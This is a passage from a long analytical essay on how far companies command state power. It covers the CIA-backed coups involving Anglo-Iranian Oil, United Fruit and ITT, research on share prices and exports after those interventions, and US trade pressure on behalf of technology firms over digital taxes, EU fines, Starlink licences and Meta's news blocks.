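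An AI company looking for light regulation, land and electricity might still find a weak state willing to pass something like the ZEDE law. Próspera made substantial progress with $166 million, a small sum by the standards of the AI industry. But its position on Roatán depends on a trade agreement that the United States negotiated and on courts in other countries, which would have to enforce any award. Unlike the East India Company, which could send its own regiments, a company today has to persuade a government to use force abroad on its behalf.

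## Cold War interventions and the companies that gained from them

During the Cold War, the United States worked covertly to remove several foreign governments that had taken property from Western companies. Three of these cases are the usual evidence that a company can get a state to use force for it. In Iran in 1953 the company was Anglo-Iranian Oil, in Guatemala in 1954 it was United Fruit, and in Chile between 1970 and 1973 it was ITT, an American telephone conglomerate. Each company wanted a government gone, and each government fell. That fits at least three explanations:

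- *The company persuaded the state.* Officials would have left the foreign government alone if the company had not lobbied them or supplied the information that alarmed them.
- *The company and the state wanted the same thing.* Officials had reasons of their own, usually fear of communism, and would have acted without the company.
- *The state used the company.* Officials pursued their own aim and drew on the company's money, ships or local contacts.

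Only the first explanation implies that the company had power over the state. Timing helps somewhat to distinguish the three, because officials who were plotting before the company lost anything probably did not need persuading. Private papers are better evidence than speeches, since a minister acting for a company would be unlikely to say so in public. The most useful evidence comes from cases where the company and the state wanted different outcomes and one of them got its way, because all three explanations predict the same events when the two agree.

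The explanations can also be true together. A company may supply much of the alarm about communism on which officials then sincerely act.

### Anglo-Iranian Oil and Iran

Anglo-Iranian Oil, now BP, ran Iran's oil fields and the refinery at Abadan until Iran nationalised them in 1951 under Prime Minister Mohammad Mossadegh. Dube, Kaplan and Naidu (2011), in *Coups, Corporations, and Classified Information*, calculated that the seized assets were worth 31% of the company's market value. The British government owned most of the shares, so it was also defending its own property when it defended the company.

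Britain organised a boycott of Iranian oil and considered seizing Abadan by force, but dropped the idea when President Truman would not support it. It then tried to get the Americans to act. According to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Britain wanted a coup to protect its oil interests and fed Washington false stories of communist penetration in Iran. Christopher Woodhouse, the British intelligence officer who took the plan to Washington in late 1952, later wrote that he emphasised the communist threat so that the Americans would not think he was asking them to rescue British oil.

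The two intelligence agencies approved the coup on June 19, 1953, Churchill on July 1 and President Eisenhower on July 11. The coup removed Mossadegh from power in August.

Some evidence suggests that the company helped plan the operation. Dube and colleagues report that its representatives met Kermit Roosevelt, the CIA officer who ran it, and that Roosevelt said the company first proposed it. His account is weak evidence, because the publisher of his 1979 memoir withdrew the first printing after BP objected to a similar claim.

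Under the 1954 settlement, Iran kept formal ownership of the oil, and a consortium of foreign companies ran the industry. Anglo-Iranian, which had once controlled the whole industry, received 40% of the consortium. American companies received another 40%, although they had not been eager to join. Stephen Krasner found in *Defending the National Interest* (1978) that U.S. officials wanted American companies in Iran for foreign policy reasons, and that the government had to downgrade a criminal antitrust case against the oil companies to a civil one to get them there.

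In Iran, most of the persuasion came from the British government, which urged the US government to intervene and presented the issue as one of communism. The American oil companies gained bargaining power only after the intervention, when the US government needed them to produce and sell the oil.

### United Fruit and Guatemala

United Fruit, a banana company based in Boston, was Guatemala's largest landowner and controlled its main railway. In 1952 President Jacobo Arbenz passed a land reform that let the government take uncultivated land from large estates and pay the owners in bonds, based on the value they had declared for tax. Guatemala offered United Fruit about $630,000 for the first large tract it took. In April 1954 the US State Department demanded almost $16 million on the company's behalf. Dube and colleagues put the value of all the expropriated property at $78 million, or 15%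 of the company's market value.

No company in these cases had better connections than United Fruit. Dube and colleagues describe Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, as a former member of its board. Thomas Cabot had at different times run the company and held a senior post at the State Department. His brother John was in charge of Latin American affairs there while the CIA planned the coup. UMBC's *Topic Background* says that Dulles and his brother John Foster, the secretary of state, both had financial ties to the company. United Fruit also paid for a publicity campaign in 1952 that portrayed Arbenz as a communist, according to a summary of the CIA's internal history published by the College of Wooster.

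In *Bitter Fruit* (1982), the journalists Stephen Schlesinger and Stephen Kinzer drew on the first government documents to become public and argued that United Fruit had persuaded the US government to intervene. In their account, the company's lobbyists and publicists created the sense of crisis, and the Dulles brothers would probably not have paid such close attention to a handful of communists in a small country if the company had not been in trouble there.

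The historian Piero Gleijeses disagreed in *Shattered Hope* (1991), for which he interviewed people who had been close to Arbenz. He found that communists were the president's closest advisers and had helped design the land reform. On this reading, American officials exaggerated the danger but noticed it without United Fruit's prompting. A Guatemalan quoted by The Foreign Service Journal (2004) believed that the Americans would have overthrown his government "even if we had grown no bananas". Secretary Dulles said much the same a few weeks before the coup. The Guatemalan's opinion is more interesting because Dulles had an obvious motive for saying so in public.

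In 1992 the CIA hired another historian, Nick Cullather, to write an account of the operation from its classified files, which he later published as *Secret History*. *Secret History* (Cullather, 2006) also found that officials worried mainly about communism and had misread their intelligence. After the coup the CIA searched Guatemalan government papers for evidence of Soviet control and found very little.

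Gleijeses and Cullather have the better evidence on what officials believed, but it does not fully answer Schlesinger and Kinzer because it does not settle where those beliefs came from. A company that spends years telling Washington that a land reform is communist may affect policy even if officials never mention the company's business in the files. Still, officials had reasons to fear the reform whoever owned the land. Gleijeses quotes a State Department official, Charles Burrows, who thought the reform would appeal to peasants in Honduras and El Salvador and unsettle those countries' governments.

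The government also acted against the company's wishes twice. In August 1952 the CIA approved an earlier plot against Arbenz, in which United Fruit was to help ship the weapons. The government cancelled it that October after word got out. United Fruit could not keep the operation going, even with a willing CIA, a ship and a rebel leader.

By 1953 the Justice Department wanted to bring an antitrust suit against United Fruit for monopolising the banana trade, but the National Security Council asked it to wait. According to a government paper reproduced by the College of Wooster, suing the company would strengthen Guatemala's president, Jacobo Arbenz, and harm US national security, "regardless of the merits of the action under U.S. law". The council discussed the suit again shortly before the coup. According to a College of Wooster summary, some of those present wanted to protect the company,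 but Secretary Dulles objected to the timing. He feared that announcing the suit in the next few days might support Arbenz's position, and thought that announcing it a month later probably would not.

Arbenz resigned on June 27, 1954. The Justice Department filed its complaint against United Fruit on July 2, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Modified Final Judgment*. Time reported that the government wanted to break up the company's structure, and suggested that the suit might destroy the "legend" that American policy in Central America existed for United Fruit's dividends. In 1958, on the eve of trial, the company accepted a settlement that required it to create a competitor. It still had 60% of the US market that year, according to Time's *Corporations*. To comply with the settlement, it sold its Guatemalan plantations to Del Monte in 1972.

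The government's suit against United Fruit is hard to reconcile with the idea that the company controlled American policy. But the suit doesn't prove that officials were indifferent to the company, since it was also a convenient way to rebut the charge that they had fought a war for it. And United Fruit did get a good deal out of the coup. *United Fruit Company Instigates a Coup in Guatemala* (Emery, 2023) recounts that the company recovered its property and that labour rights shrank severely under the new regime. The best reading is that the company and the government wanted the same thing, and that the company did a lot to raise the alarm while the government decided when to act and when to stop protecting it.

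### ITT and Chile

ITT owned 70% of Chile's telephone company. Salvador Allende, a socialist, won the presidential election in September 1970, and his government took over the telephone company's management a year later. Dube and colleagues value ITT's loss at $107 million, only about 4% of its market value. The copper company Anaconda lost more, $320 million or two-thirds of its value, but ITT is the famous case because a newspaper columnist published its internal papers in 1972.

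Those papers led to hearings in the US Senate, and a Senate committee under Frank Church later investigated the CIA's work in Chile as a whole. ITT and the CIA had each tried to use the other, without much success. ITT's board included John McCone, a former director of the CIA, and the company offered the agency $1 million to help keep Allende out of office. The CIA declined the money but advised ITT on how to get funds to Allende's conservative opponent, and ITT passed on at least $350,000. After the election, a CIA official suggested to ITT that American banks and companies delay credit and deliveries to damage Chile's economy, but ITT's managers rejected the idea as unworkable.

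President Nixon had already ordered the CIA on September 15, 1970 to stop Allende from taking office. He had been listening to businessmen, among them the owner of Chile's largest newspaper, who saw senior officials that morning. But American hostility to Allende long predated ITT's troubles. The CIA had secretly paid for the campaign of Eduardo Frei, who beat Allende in 1964, and kept supporting him in office. As Dube and colleagues note, the nationalisation of Chilean copper began under Frei, on terms less harsh than Allende's. The US government was therefore willing to back a president who was taking over American mines as long as he was not a Marxist.

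In September 1970, US intelligence agencies concluded that the United States had no vital national interests in Chile and that Allende would not change the military balance, but that there would be economic losses. Someone who thinks that policy served business can reasonably ask what other interests were left to defend. The agencies cited prestige, since an elected Marxist would be a political and psychological setback. *Fighting Third World Nationalism*, a study of American interventions, argues instead that the deeper aim in both Iran and Chile was to remove nationalists who resisted an open world economy. If so, officials were serving American business in general and did not need a request from any particular company.

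The CIA spent about $8 million in Chile between 1970 and the military coup of September 11, 1973. The Church committee found no evidence that the United States took a direct part in the coup, though historians still argue about how much earlier US efforts had encouraged the officers. In 1974 the military government agreed to pay ITT about $125 million. ITT had meanwhile claimed on its political risk insurance with a US government agency. The agency refused to pay, partly because ITT had helped to provoke the seizure of its property, but ITT won the claim in arbitration.

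### Share prices after secret authorisations

Individual cases leave a lot to interpretation, and two groups of economists have tried to measure what companies gained. Dube and colleagues tested whether the shares of expropriated companies rose when governments secretly approved coups. They began with a list of CIA operations and kept those that aimed at regime change, had declassified planning documents, and targeted a government that had taken property from a listed multinational. This left operations in Iran, Guatemala, Congo, Cuba and Chile. They identified 22 decisions in the documents, most of which made a coup more likely and some of which cancelled one.

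They then estimated, for each company *f* on each day *t*,

*R*<sub>ft</sub> = *X*<sub>t</sub>*β*<sub>f</sub> + *γ*<sub>c</sub>*E*<sub>ft</sub> + *ε*<sub>ft</sub>

Here *R* is the return on the company's shares, and *X* contains four standard measures of wider stock market movements. The company's exposure is the value of its expropriated assets as a share of its market value. *E* equals this exposure in the days just after a decision and zero otherwise. The coefficient *γ* is the daily *abnormal return* (the return after allowing for market movements) in country *c* for a company that had lost everything.

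The shares of a company that had lost everything rose by an average of 9.4% over four days, with a standard error of 2.7 points, and by 13.4% over sixteen days. Real companies had lost much less, so their gains were smaller. United Fruit's shares rose by about 2.4% per authorisation, or roughly $13 million on a market value of $531 million. For ITT in Chile, the same calculation gives a rise of less than 0.1%, and the Chilean estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. There was no effect in Cuba either, perhaps because newspapers had already exposed the invasion plans.

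Several checks support the result. Excluding every day on which the New York Times mentioned the country and its leader raises it to 12.5%. Shifting the dates by five days or more in either direction makes it disappear. Of the 22 decisions, 18 were followed by returns above the normal median, which would happen by chance about once in 300 tries.

This is strong evidence that secrets leaked and that traders expected the companies to profit. In the four countries where the target government fell, the authorisations added about three times as much to share prices as the new governments' first day did. The price rises are much weaker evidence that companies controlled the decisions, because a share price rises on good news whether or not the company caused it. Dube and colleagues say they cannot identify who was trading or whether economic motives were decisive.

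Some findings by Dube and colleagues count against company control. Shares did not fall in the weeks before an authorisation, so officials were not responding to a sudden drop in a company's fortunes. Shares also rose on approvals that governments later withdrew, so companies with a lot to gain could not hold officials to their plans. In Guatemala, United Fruit's estimated return was negative during the coup, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out chance. They attribute the fall to the first junta, which did not support giving back the company's land. The shares jumped on the first day after the coup, but several interim governments held power before the CIA's candidate took over and eventually returned the property.

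The sample also contains only governments that had seized foreign property, so it cannot show that seizing property made a coup more likely. Showing this would require comparing them with governments that seized property and were left alone, such as Bolivia's. Bolivia nationalised its largest tin mines in 1952, and the Eisenhower administration sent it aid.

### American exports after interventions

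*Commercial Imperialism?* (Berger, Easterly and colleagues, 2013) examines whether American firms sold more in countries whose leaders owed their position to the CIA. It covers 166 countries between 1947 and 1989, 51 of which had at least one successful intervention. It counts a country as under US influence in any year when the CIA had installed its leader or was covertly keeping that leader in power. Chile, for example, counts from 1964 to 1970 and from 1973 to 1988.

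Their model relates the logarithm of a country's imports from the United States, as a share of its GDP, to whether the country was under US influence that year. It controls for permanent differences between countries, worldwide changes from year to year, and the usual determinants of trade, such as distance and trade agreements. The coefficient on influence was 0.293, which they interpret as a 29% rise, though converting from logarithms exactly gives 34%. For a typical country, imports from the United States rose from 0.20% of GDP to 0.26%. Total imports did not change, so American goods displaced those of other countries. Exports to the United States did not rise.

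Most of the increase seems to have come from governments' own purchasing. The estimated effect is close to zero for a hypothetical country with no government spending, and about 37% where the government accounted for 28% of the economy. The effect was largest in industries where American producers were relatively uncompetitive, as one would expect if governments were choosing suppliers for political reasons rather than on price. American aid explains at most 16% of the increase. Covert CIA aid might explain more, but nobody has the data. The estimate also depends somewhat on method. Comparing only the years on either side of an intervention's start or end gives a rise of 8.5%, which could be due to chance. Berger and colleagues expect that comparison to understate the effect, since interventions covered only part of those years.

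"Commercial Imperialism?" suggests that American firms most likely lobbied Washington to obtain sales to governments the CIA supported, but the paper has no direct observations of lobbying. A dictator who depended on the CIA might have bought American tractors to please Washington without being asked. The paper also finds no increase in American investment in these countries. The average intervention therefore benefited exporters selling to ministries rather than companies with large investments abroad, such as United Fruit and ITT. In a footnote, the paper accepts most historians' view that fear of communism was the main motive for the interventions, so the sales seem to have been a benefit of decisions made for other reasons.

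### Krasner's case for the state

Krasner's *Defending the National Interest* is the most systematic argument that the US government had aims of its own. He studied decades of disputes over American investment in foreign raw materials. By "the state" he meant mainly the White House and the State Department, and he found that they consistently cared least about competitive markets and low prices, more about secure supplies, and most about general foreign policy.

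He also found that companies could block a policy that needed their cooperation, as the oil companies did over Iran, or one that needed approval from Congress, where they had allies. They did badly when they asked for protection abroad. In 1919 Woodrow Wilson refused to send troops to protect American interests in Mexico, and in 1966 the State Department eased economic pressure on Peru even though Exxon wanted to keep it strong. In every case he studied after 1945 in which the United States was prepared to use force, the aim was to keep communists out of power.

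This is the right kind of evidence, because Krasner concentrates on disagreements. If companies directed foreign policy, Exxon should have won in Peru.

But Krasner makes his argument easier than it should be by defining the national interest as whatever central decision-makers consistently sought. If some of those people came from the companies or learned about Guatemala from United Fruit's publicists, the "national interest" already includes the company's interest. His answer to the claim that the state was protecting capitalism as a whole is also less secure. He argues that American leaders pursued anti-communism so irrationally, above all in Vietnam, that they damaged their own society, which a state looking after capitalism would not have done. But a state trying to protect capitalism could do it incompetently. Krasner himself regarded this as the hardest dispute to settle, and it remains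 so. Still, his evidence is more than enough to reject the simpler claim that large companies could get an intervention on demand.

Judged by who could overrule whom, all three companies had only influence. None commanded the forces involved, and none could make Washington continue when it wanted to stop. United Fruit had the most influence, yet its own government sued it within a week of the coup. ITT could not get the CIA to accept its money. Anglo-Iranian was largely an arm of the British state, and it came out of the coup with less than half of what it had before.

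The distinction mattered little to Guatemalans, who could not vote out the Dulles brothers or take back the land again. The intervention would have been no easier to resist if United Fruit had commanded it. The distinction did matter in Washington, where a president who saw no communist threat could easily refuse a company's request, as happened with Exxon in Peru.

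## Diplomatic and trade pressure for technology companies

When a foreign law costs an American technology company money, the US government's usual way to apply pressure today is to threaten a tariff. The tariff falls on the other country's winemakers, steelworkers and car factories, which have no part in the dispute, and it can cost that country far more than the law would raise. Companies cannot impose tariffs, so they have to persuade a government to do it.

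The main legal route is Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. As Qazinform's *Trump threatens EU with trade probe over fines against US tech giants* explains, this law lets the US government investigate foreign trade practices that it considers unfair, and retaliate. A complaint becomes a demand in roughly five steps:

1. A company or trade association complains to the US Trade Representative (USTR), to Congress or in public.
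2. USTR opens an investigation, invites comments and consults the foreign government.
3. USTR decides whether the practice is unreasonable or discriminatory and burdens American commerce.
4. If it does, USTR proposes a response, usually a tariff, and invites more comments.
5. The foreign government changes its law, negotiates or accepts the tariff.

Section 301 became more important in February 2026, when the Supreme Court struck down many of the tariffs that President Trump had imposed under emergency powers. Trump replaced them with a 10% global tariff, but under a law that limits such tariffs to 150 days, according to Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026). National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026) describes how the administration has since used Section 301 to rebuild its tariffs. In March 2026, USTR opened investigations into excess manufacturing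 capacity in 16 economies. On November 25, it ruled against 14 of them and proposed tariffs of up to 15% on goods from the EU, or 20% if consultations are unsatisfactory. Hearings start in late January, so the EU has two months to make an offer.

### Digital services taxes

Countries normally tax a foreign company's profits only if it has offices or staff there. A search company can therefore sell advertising to French shops and book the profit in Ireland. A *digital services tax* instead applies to the revenue a company makes from a country's users, wherever it books the profit.

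The burden of a revenue tax depends on the company's profit margin. Townhall's *Brussels’ Spending Ambitions Are No Excuse to Tax American Innovation* (2026), an opinion column against these taxes, gives the example of a company with a 5% margin, which would lose 60% of its profits to a 3% tax on revenue. Google's parent company, Alphabet, keeps roughly 30% of its revenue as profit, so the same tax would take about 10% of its profits.

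American companies pay an estimated $2.96 billion a year in digital services taxes, according to Townhall, and could pay $9.6 billion by 2030 if more countries adopt them. Even the larger sum is less than a tenth of what Alphabet alone earned in 2025. The companies pass on some of the cost. After Britain introduced a 2% tax in 2020, Amazon raised its fees for British sellers and Google added a 2% surcharge to advertising shown in the UK.

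#### The first investigations

In July 2019 France adopted a 3% tax on companies with digital revenue above €750 million worldwide and €25 million in France. The Office of the U.S. Trade Representative (USTR) opened an investigation the day before the French Senate's final vote. Amazon, Facebook and Google testified against the tax that August, and in December USTR found it discriminatory and proposed tariffs of up to 100% on $2.4 billion of French goods, including champagne and cheese. Most of the companies large enough to owe the tax were American, but France replied that its thresholds applied to companies of any nationality, and the tax also covered Criteo, a French advertising company.

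France agreed to delay collection of its digital services tax during 2020 and then resumed it. The Trump administration announced a 25% tariff on $1.3 billion of French goods but suspended it before it took effect. USTR had also opened investigations of nine other countries and the EU. In June 2021, the Biden administration announced tariffs on six of those countries and immediately suspended them. France, Italy, Spain, Austria and the UK all kept their taxes.

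#### The OECD and G7 deals

The suspensions gave time for talks at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries that coordinates international tax rules. In October 2021, 136 countries agreed on a plan with two parts. *Pillar One* would let a country tax a share of the profits that the largest multinationals made from customers there, even if they had no office in the country. In return, governments would drop their digital services taxes. *Pillar Two* set a minimum tax of 15% on large companies' profits.

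Amazon, Facebook and Google had all welcomed the emerging deal because it promised to replace many national taxes with one set of rules. But Pillar One needed a treaty, and the US Senate never ratified one. In January 2025, in his first week back in office, Trump signed an order withdrawing the US from the Pillar One talks, according to Interfax's *Трамп поручил расследовать действия ЕС в отношении технологических компаний США*. He called the deal discriminatory towards American companies. Countries that had promised to scrap their taxes under the deal no longer had a reason to do so.

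Congress then threatened, through Section 899 of the 2025 budget bill, to raise US taxes on investors from countries with digital services taxes or certain Pillar Two rules. In June 2025 the other members of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, agreed to exempt American-owned corporate groups from the main parts of the Pillar Two minimum tax, and Congress dropped the clause. More than 140 countries accepted the exemption in January 2026. It benefits American multinationals in every industry, but the digital services taxes that technology companies particularly objected to stayed in place.

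#### Canada

Canada's 3% tax applied to revenue going back to 2022, so the first payment, due on June 30, 2025, would have cost American companies about $2 billion. On June 27 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada, and two days later Canada withdrew the tax to restart them. Parliament repealed it in March 2026, as BetaKit's *Feds reveal streams behind $1-billion VC initiative as budget becomes law* reports.

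Canada could have lost far more in exports than the tax would have raised. Its Parliamentary Budget Officer had expected the tax to raise C$7.2 billion over five years, or about US$1 billion a year. Canada sold roughly US$410 billion of goods to the United States in 2024, so losing even 1% of those sales would have cost exporters about four times the annual revenue from the tax. Canada had gone ahead with the tax despite years of complaints from the companies and the Biden administration's 2024 request for formal consultations under the two countries' trade agreement. It gave way when Trump put the whole trading relationship at risk.

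Canada made further concessions in 2026. Its broadcasting regulator had required foreign streaming services to pay 5% of their Canadian revenue towards local film and television, then decided to raise this to 15%. The Motion Picture Association, which represents large studios and streaming services, condemned the increase, and the US ambassador called for its repeal. Broadband Breakfast's *Canadian Government Backs Off ‘Netflix Tax’* (2026) reports that the government shelved the increase in June and promised the industry C$600 million of public money instead. In July the government told a court that it would end the 5% requirement as well. The minister responsible said the June decision was meant to keep prices down. Mondaq's *Hitting Rewind For Streaming Services* (2026) says that trade tensions were probably part of the reason. Canada and the United States were discussing the renewal of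 their trade agreement at the time, which supports this view.

Canada's concessions did not secure a deal. Talks collapsed in August 2026, and 50% tariffs took effect on a range of Canadian goods (Karadeglija, *After U.S. targets culture, Bloc asks Carney to backtrack on DST*, 2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney said he ended the talks partly because of American pressure over rules on how prominently streaming services display Canadian programmes. Canada refused this demand after giving up two policies that raised money, the digital services tax and streaming services' payments for Canadian content. In September, Carney still declined to restore either policy (Karadeglija, *Carney says he won't backtrack on digital services tax, streamers' CanCon payments*, 2026).

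#### The European proposal

On June 26, 2026, Trump threatened a 100% tariff on all goods from any country that imposed a digital services tax on American companies, and said the tariff would override existing trade deals. European leaders continued to discuss such a tax. On November 21, António Costa, who chairs their meetings as president of the European Council, proposed a 3% levy to help fund the EU's 2028–2034 budget. The levy would replace a more general corporate tax that had proved controversial, according to Euronews' *EU budget* (2026). The European Commission expected a similar tax it proposed in 2018 to raise about €5 billion a year.

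The proposed EU levy would apply to companies with global revenue above €750 million and digital revenue in the EU of at least €50 million. Peters (2026), in *Digital Services Tax*, set out the objections of a trade association for computer and communications companies shortly before EU leaders met to discuss the levy. The US State Department also opposed it. TechCentral.ie's *White House opposes proposed European tax on Big Tech* reports that 11 technology trade associations warned of aggressive retaliation. The associations could use the American threat as an argument with EU officials whether or not they had asked the US government to make it.

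A new EU tax needs the agreement of all 27 members, so American pressure has to sway only one of them to block it. Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, and Malta oppose the proposed digital levy, though not necessarily because of threats from Washington. France, Italy, Spain and Denmark support it, and Germany is open to it. According to Chapman's *'Tide is turning'*, which summarises reporting by Politico, many European governments have become less afraid of a clash since Trump's party lost the midterm elections in November. One diplomat said that much of what Europe feared from Washington had already happened. If the leaders agree, talks on the law would follow in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *EU Budget Talks Revive Proposed 3% Digital Levy for 2028-2034* (2026).

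### Licences for Starlink

Most of the companies in the tax disputes wanted governments not to interfere, but Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, needed a license from each country where it wanted to sell access. In May 2025, two investigations described how American diplomats had helped Starlink.

The Washington Post's *U.S. pushes nations facing tariffs to approve Musk's Starlink, cables show* (2025) used internal State Department messages to show that Secretary of State Marco Rubio and American embassies pressed governments to clear obstacles for US satellite companies, often naming Starlink. Lesotho, a small country in southern Africa, gave Starlink a ten-year licence soon after Trump announced a 50% tariff on its goods. According to a State Department memo, Lesotho's government hoped the licence would show goodwill in the trade talks.

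ProPublica's *The Trump Administration Leaned on African Countries* (2025) reconstructed the campaign in Gambia from documents and interviews. In February 2025 the American ambassador, Sharon Cromer, visited the communications minister, Lamin Jabbi, who had been slow to approve Starlink's application. According to two people present and notes from the meeting, she listed American aid to Gambia and mentioned that some of it was under review, including a $25 million electricity project. Jabbi's deputy took this as a veiled threat. In March, after Jabbi and Starlink's representatives had met in Washington without reaching an agreement, Cromer wrote to Gambia's president asking him to help the company get its approvals. Starlink still had no licence when ProPublica published the article.

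The documents show that diplomats lobbied for Starlink and coordinated with its executives, and that Lesotho's government thought a licence might help it in trade talks. They do not contain an offer of lower tariffs in exchange for a licence, as the Washington Post acknowledged. The link between aid and the licence in Gambia is also an inference, though a reasonable one for officials to draw when an ambassador raises both in the same conversation. Neither investigation shows that Musk ordered the campaign, but he was then a government employee overseeing cuts to foreign aid, so a minister in a poor country could not safely assume that aid and a Starlink licence were unrelated.

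Embassies have long promoted their countries' exports, and the State Department defended its work as support for an American company against Chinese competitors. Lobbying for a licence is ordinary commercial diplomacy. It becomes coercion when the host government believes it will lose something unrelated if it refuses, and Gambia and Lesotho had more reason to believe that than a rich country would.

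### Fines that Europe kept imposing

The EU has changed much less under pressure than Canada. The EU's Digital Markets Act sets rules for the largest online platforms, such as a ban on ranking their own services above rivals' in search results. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the act. In July 2026 it fined Google €890 million, €460 million for favouring its own services in search and €430 million for restricting app developers, according to RedState's *Europe Has Been Cashing in on American Tech* (2026), a partisan article that supports retaliation.

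Three weeks before that fine, the EU's highest court upheld a separate €4.1 billion penalty on Google for the conditions it attached to its Android phone software. Financial Express' *Europe’s top court upholds Google’s €4.1 billion antitrust fine* puts Google's total EU antitrust fines over the past decade at nearly €11 billion. The courts sometimes rule against the Commission. A lower court had reduced the Android fine, and a 2024 ruling annulled a fine of €1.49 billion.

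The American response went through the usual steps very quickly, and then stalled:

- On July 21, 2026 Stanciuc (2026), in *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*, reported that members of Congress wanted a Section 301 investigation of the EU's technology laws.
- On July 23 the Commission fined Google. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, said that real dialogue required a "ceasefire".
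- On July 24 Trump announced that an investigation would begin immediately and that he expected to impose substantial tariffs.
- In October a Washington group called Public Policy Solutions began a six-figure advertising campaign urging him to follow through.
- On November 28 a column in Townhall, *Despite Midterm Sweep, Trump Can Fulfill His Day One Promise to Americans* (2026), was still asking the administration to open the investigation formally.

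Trump's list of what Europe had taken from American companies included $15 billion from Apple. Most of that was presumably the €13 billion, plus interest, that the EU made Ireland collect from Apple as back taxes rather than as a fine.

Washington has used other kinds of pressure. In December 2025 the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had overseen the EU's technology laws, from entering the United States. In October 2026 the administration repeated that it would not lower tariffs on European steel unless the EU softened its enforcement of the Digital Markets Act, according to a Politico report quoted by Penfrat (2026). That month the American ambassador to the EU also warned that European companies could face "devastating" retaliation if Brussels restricted their American rivals, according to *US Ambassador Warns EU Of ‘Devastating’ Retaliation Over Tech Restrictions*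 (Evans, 2026).

In September 2026, the US Justice Department asked an EU court for permission to support Musk's social network X in its appeal against a €120 million fine, according to International Business Times' *US Justice Department Formally Joins Musk's Legal Fight*. The European Commission had imposed the fine in December 2025, partly for a misleading system of verification badges. The department argues that the Commission exceeded its jurisdiction. EU judges will decide that question and whether the United States may take part in the case.

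Europe has been firm only up to a point. The Digital Markets Act allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide revenue, or more than $35 billion for Alphabet. The July fine was under 3% of that maximum. American threats may have kept it low, or the Commission may have thought it proportionate; published evidence does not yet show which. Bradford (2026), in *Comment la technologie redessine l’ordre mondial*, notes that the EU is also simplifying its AI rules, but attributes this to worries about competitiveness and growth. She argues that companies must pay digital taxes and cannot offer services that break a country's laws, so the outcome depends on whether governments are willing to use their power.

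### Meta's news blocks

A company without its home government's support can usually threaten only to withdraw its own product. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has done this twice over laws intended to make platforms pay for news.

In February 2021 Meta stopped Australians from seeing or sharing news on Facebook. Australia's parliament was about to pass a law that would let an arbitrator set how much a platform paid publishers if they failed to agree. The block also removed the pages of health departments, emergency services and charities. Within a week the government agreed to amendments, including a requirement to consider a platform's existing deals with publishers before applying the law to it. Meta restored the news and signed deals, and parliament passed the law, which was now much less likely to apply to Meta. When Meta announced in 2024 that it would not renew its deals, Australia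 proposed a charge on platforms that refused to pay publishers.

Canada passed a similar law in 2023, and Meta began blocking news there in August. This time the government did not amend the law to bring the news back. Google agreed to pay Canadian publishers C$100 million a year in return for an exemption, but Meta paid nothing and kept the block. A year later the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian research group, estimated in *Old News, New Reality* (2024) that Canadian outlets had lost 85% of their engagement on Facebook and Instagram.

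Meta complied with the Canadian law by blocking news, since the law covered only platforms that carried it. This made the policy fail on Meta's own platforms, but Meta could not force Canada to repeal the law. A company's threat to leave a market is less credible when that market matters more to it. Bradford recalls that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that the company might leave the EU because of its rules, then retracted the threat within days.

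Meta's block on news in Canada mainly hurt Canadian publishers, whom the Online News Act was supposed to help. Trump's tariff threat in June 2025 put Canadian exporters at risk, and Canada gave up its digital services tax within two days.

### Who gained the power?

The three explanations for the Cold War interventions were that the company persuaded the state, that both wanted the same thing, or that the state used the company. The technology companies did try persuasion. Atal and colleagues estimate that technology oligarchs donated nearly $400 million to Trump's 2024 campaign. A president would also probably not take an interest in app store rules if Apple and Google had never complained about them.

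The US government also had its own reasons to oppose foreign digital taxes. Profits that France taxes are harder for the United States to tax, and administrations of both parties opposed the taxes even though their relations with the industry were very different. Interests that the government shared with technology companies explain most of its opposition.

The disagreements suggest that Washington was in charge. Trump left the OECD talks although the largest companies had welcomed the deal, which helped preserve the taxes they wanted to end. USTR completed 14 investigations for manufacturing, while the one Trump had promised technology companies was still unopened four months later. Politico expects an investigation of "digital discrimination" to follow. In Canada, the administration accepted the concessions but still imposed high tariffs on other goods. This is consistent with the government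 using the companies' grievances as one item in a much larger negotiation.

The companies may also be losing business because of American pressure. Costa's budget would favour European firms in EU-funded defence purchases, and four European telecoms companies are exploring a joint bid for satellite spectrum. Europe had reasons to want its own suppliers before Trump returned to office, and each American threat on behalf of an American supplier adds to them.

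Starlink is the strongest example of persuasion, because the help went specifically to one company, whose owner had a position in the government. But rivalry with China could explain the same diplomatic cables. Evidence that embassies pressed equally hard for Starlink's American competitors, or kept pressing for Starlink after Musk left the government, would favour rivalry as the explanation.

In all these cases the companies had only influence, because the US government decided whether to make a threat and when to drop it. Canada lost some of its freedom over taxation to the United States. Google saved money but gained no say over Canadian taxes. If a later administration offered to accept Google's fines in return for lower European tariffs on American beef, Google could lobby against the deal but could not stop it.

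## Company influence over AI rules at home

Foreign rules cost American technology companies money, but rules at home determine what they may build and whom they may sell it to. Since 2025 AI companies have tried hard to shape those rules, often with direct access to the president. They have also lost some contests they cared about and have fought each other. A company can be credited with an outcome if it wanted the outcome, acted to get it, and officials would probably have decided otherwise had it not acted. The last condition is hard to judge because the Trump administration already wanted light regulation when it took office.

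### How companies influence rules

Political scientists distinguish between companies' instrumental and structural power. Companies exert *instrumental power* deliberately, through lobbying, donations and personal access. They have *structural power* even if no one lobbies, because governments need them to invest.

Charles Lindblom gave the best-known account of structural power in *The Market as Prison* (1982). Private companies make most decisions about investment and jobs. If a government plans a rule that would lower profits, each company may respond by investing less, without consulting the others or meaning to punish anyone. Unemployment rises, voters blame the government, and politicians who foresee this drop the rule. Lindblom called the market a prison because the penalty follows automatically.

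Officials have to guess how companies would react, and companies have an incentive to alarm them. In November 2026 Dina Powell McCormick, who has led Meta's efforts to win over Washington, said that every large cloud company was considering data centres outside the United States. Hindustan Times' *She Brought Meta and Trump Together* reports that Trump warned the same month that the federal government would penalise companies that built them abroad. A threat to leave therefore does not always work, because a government can threaten penalties in return.

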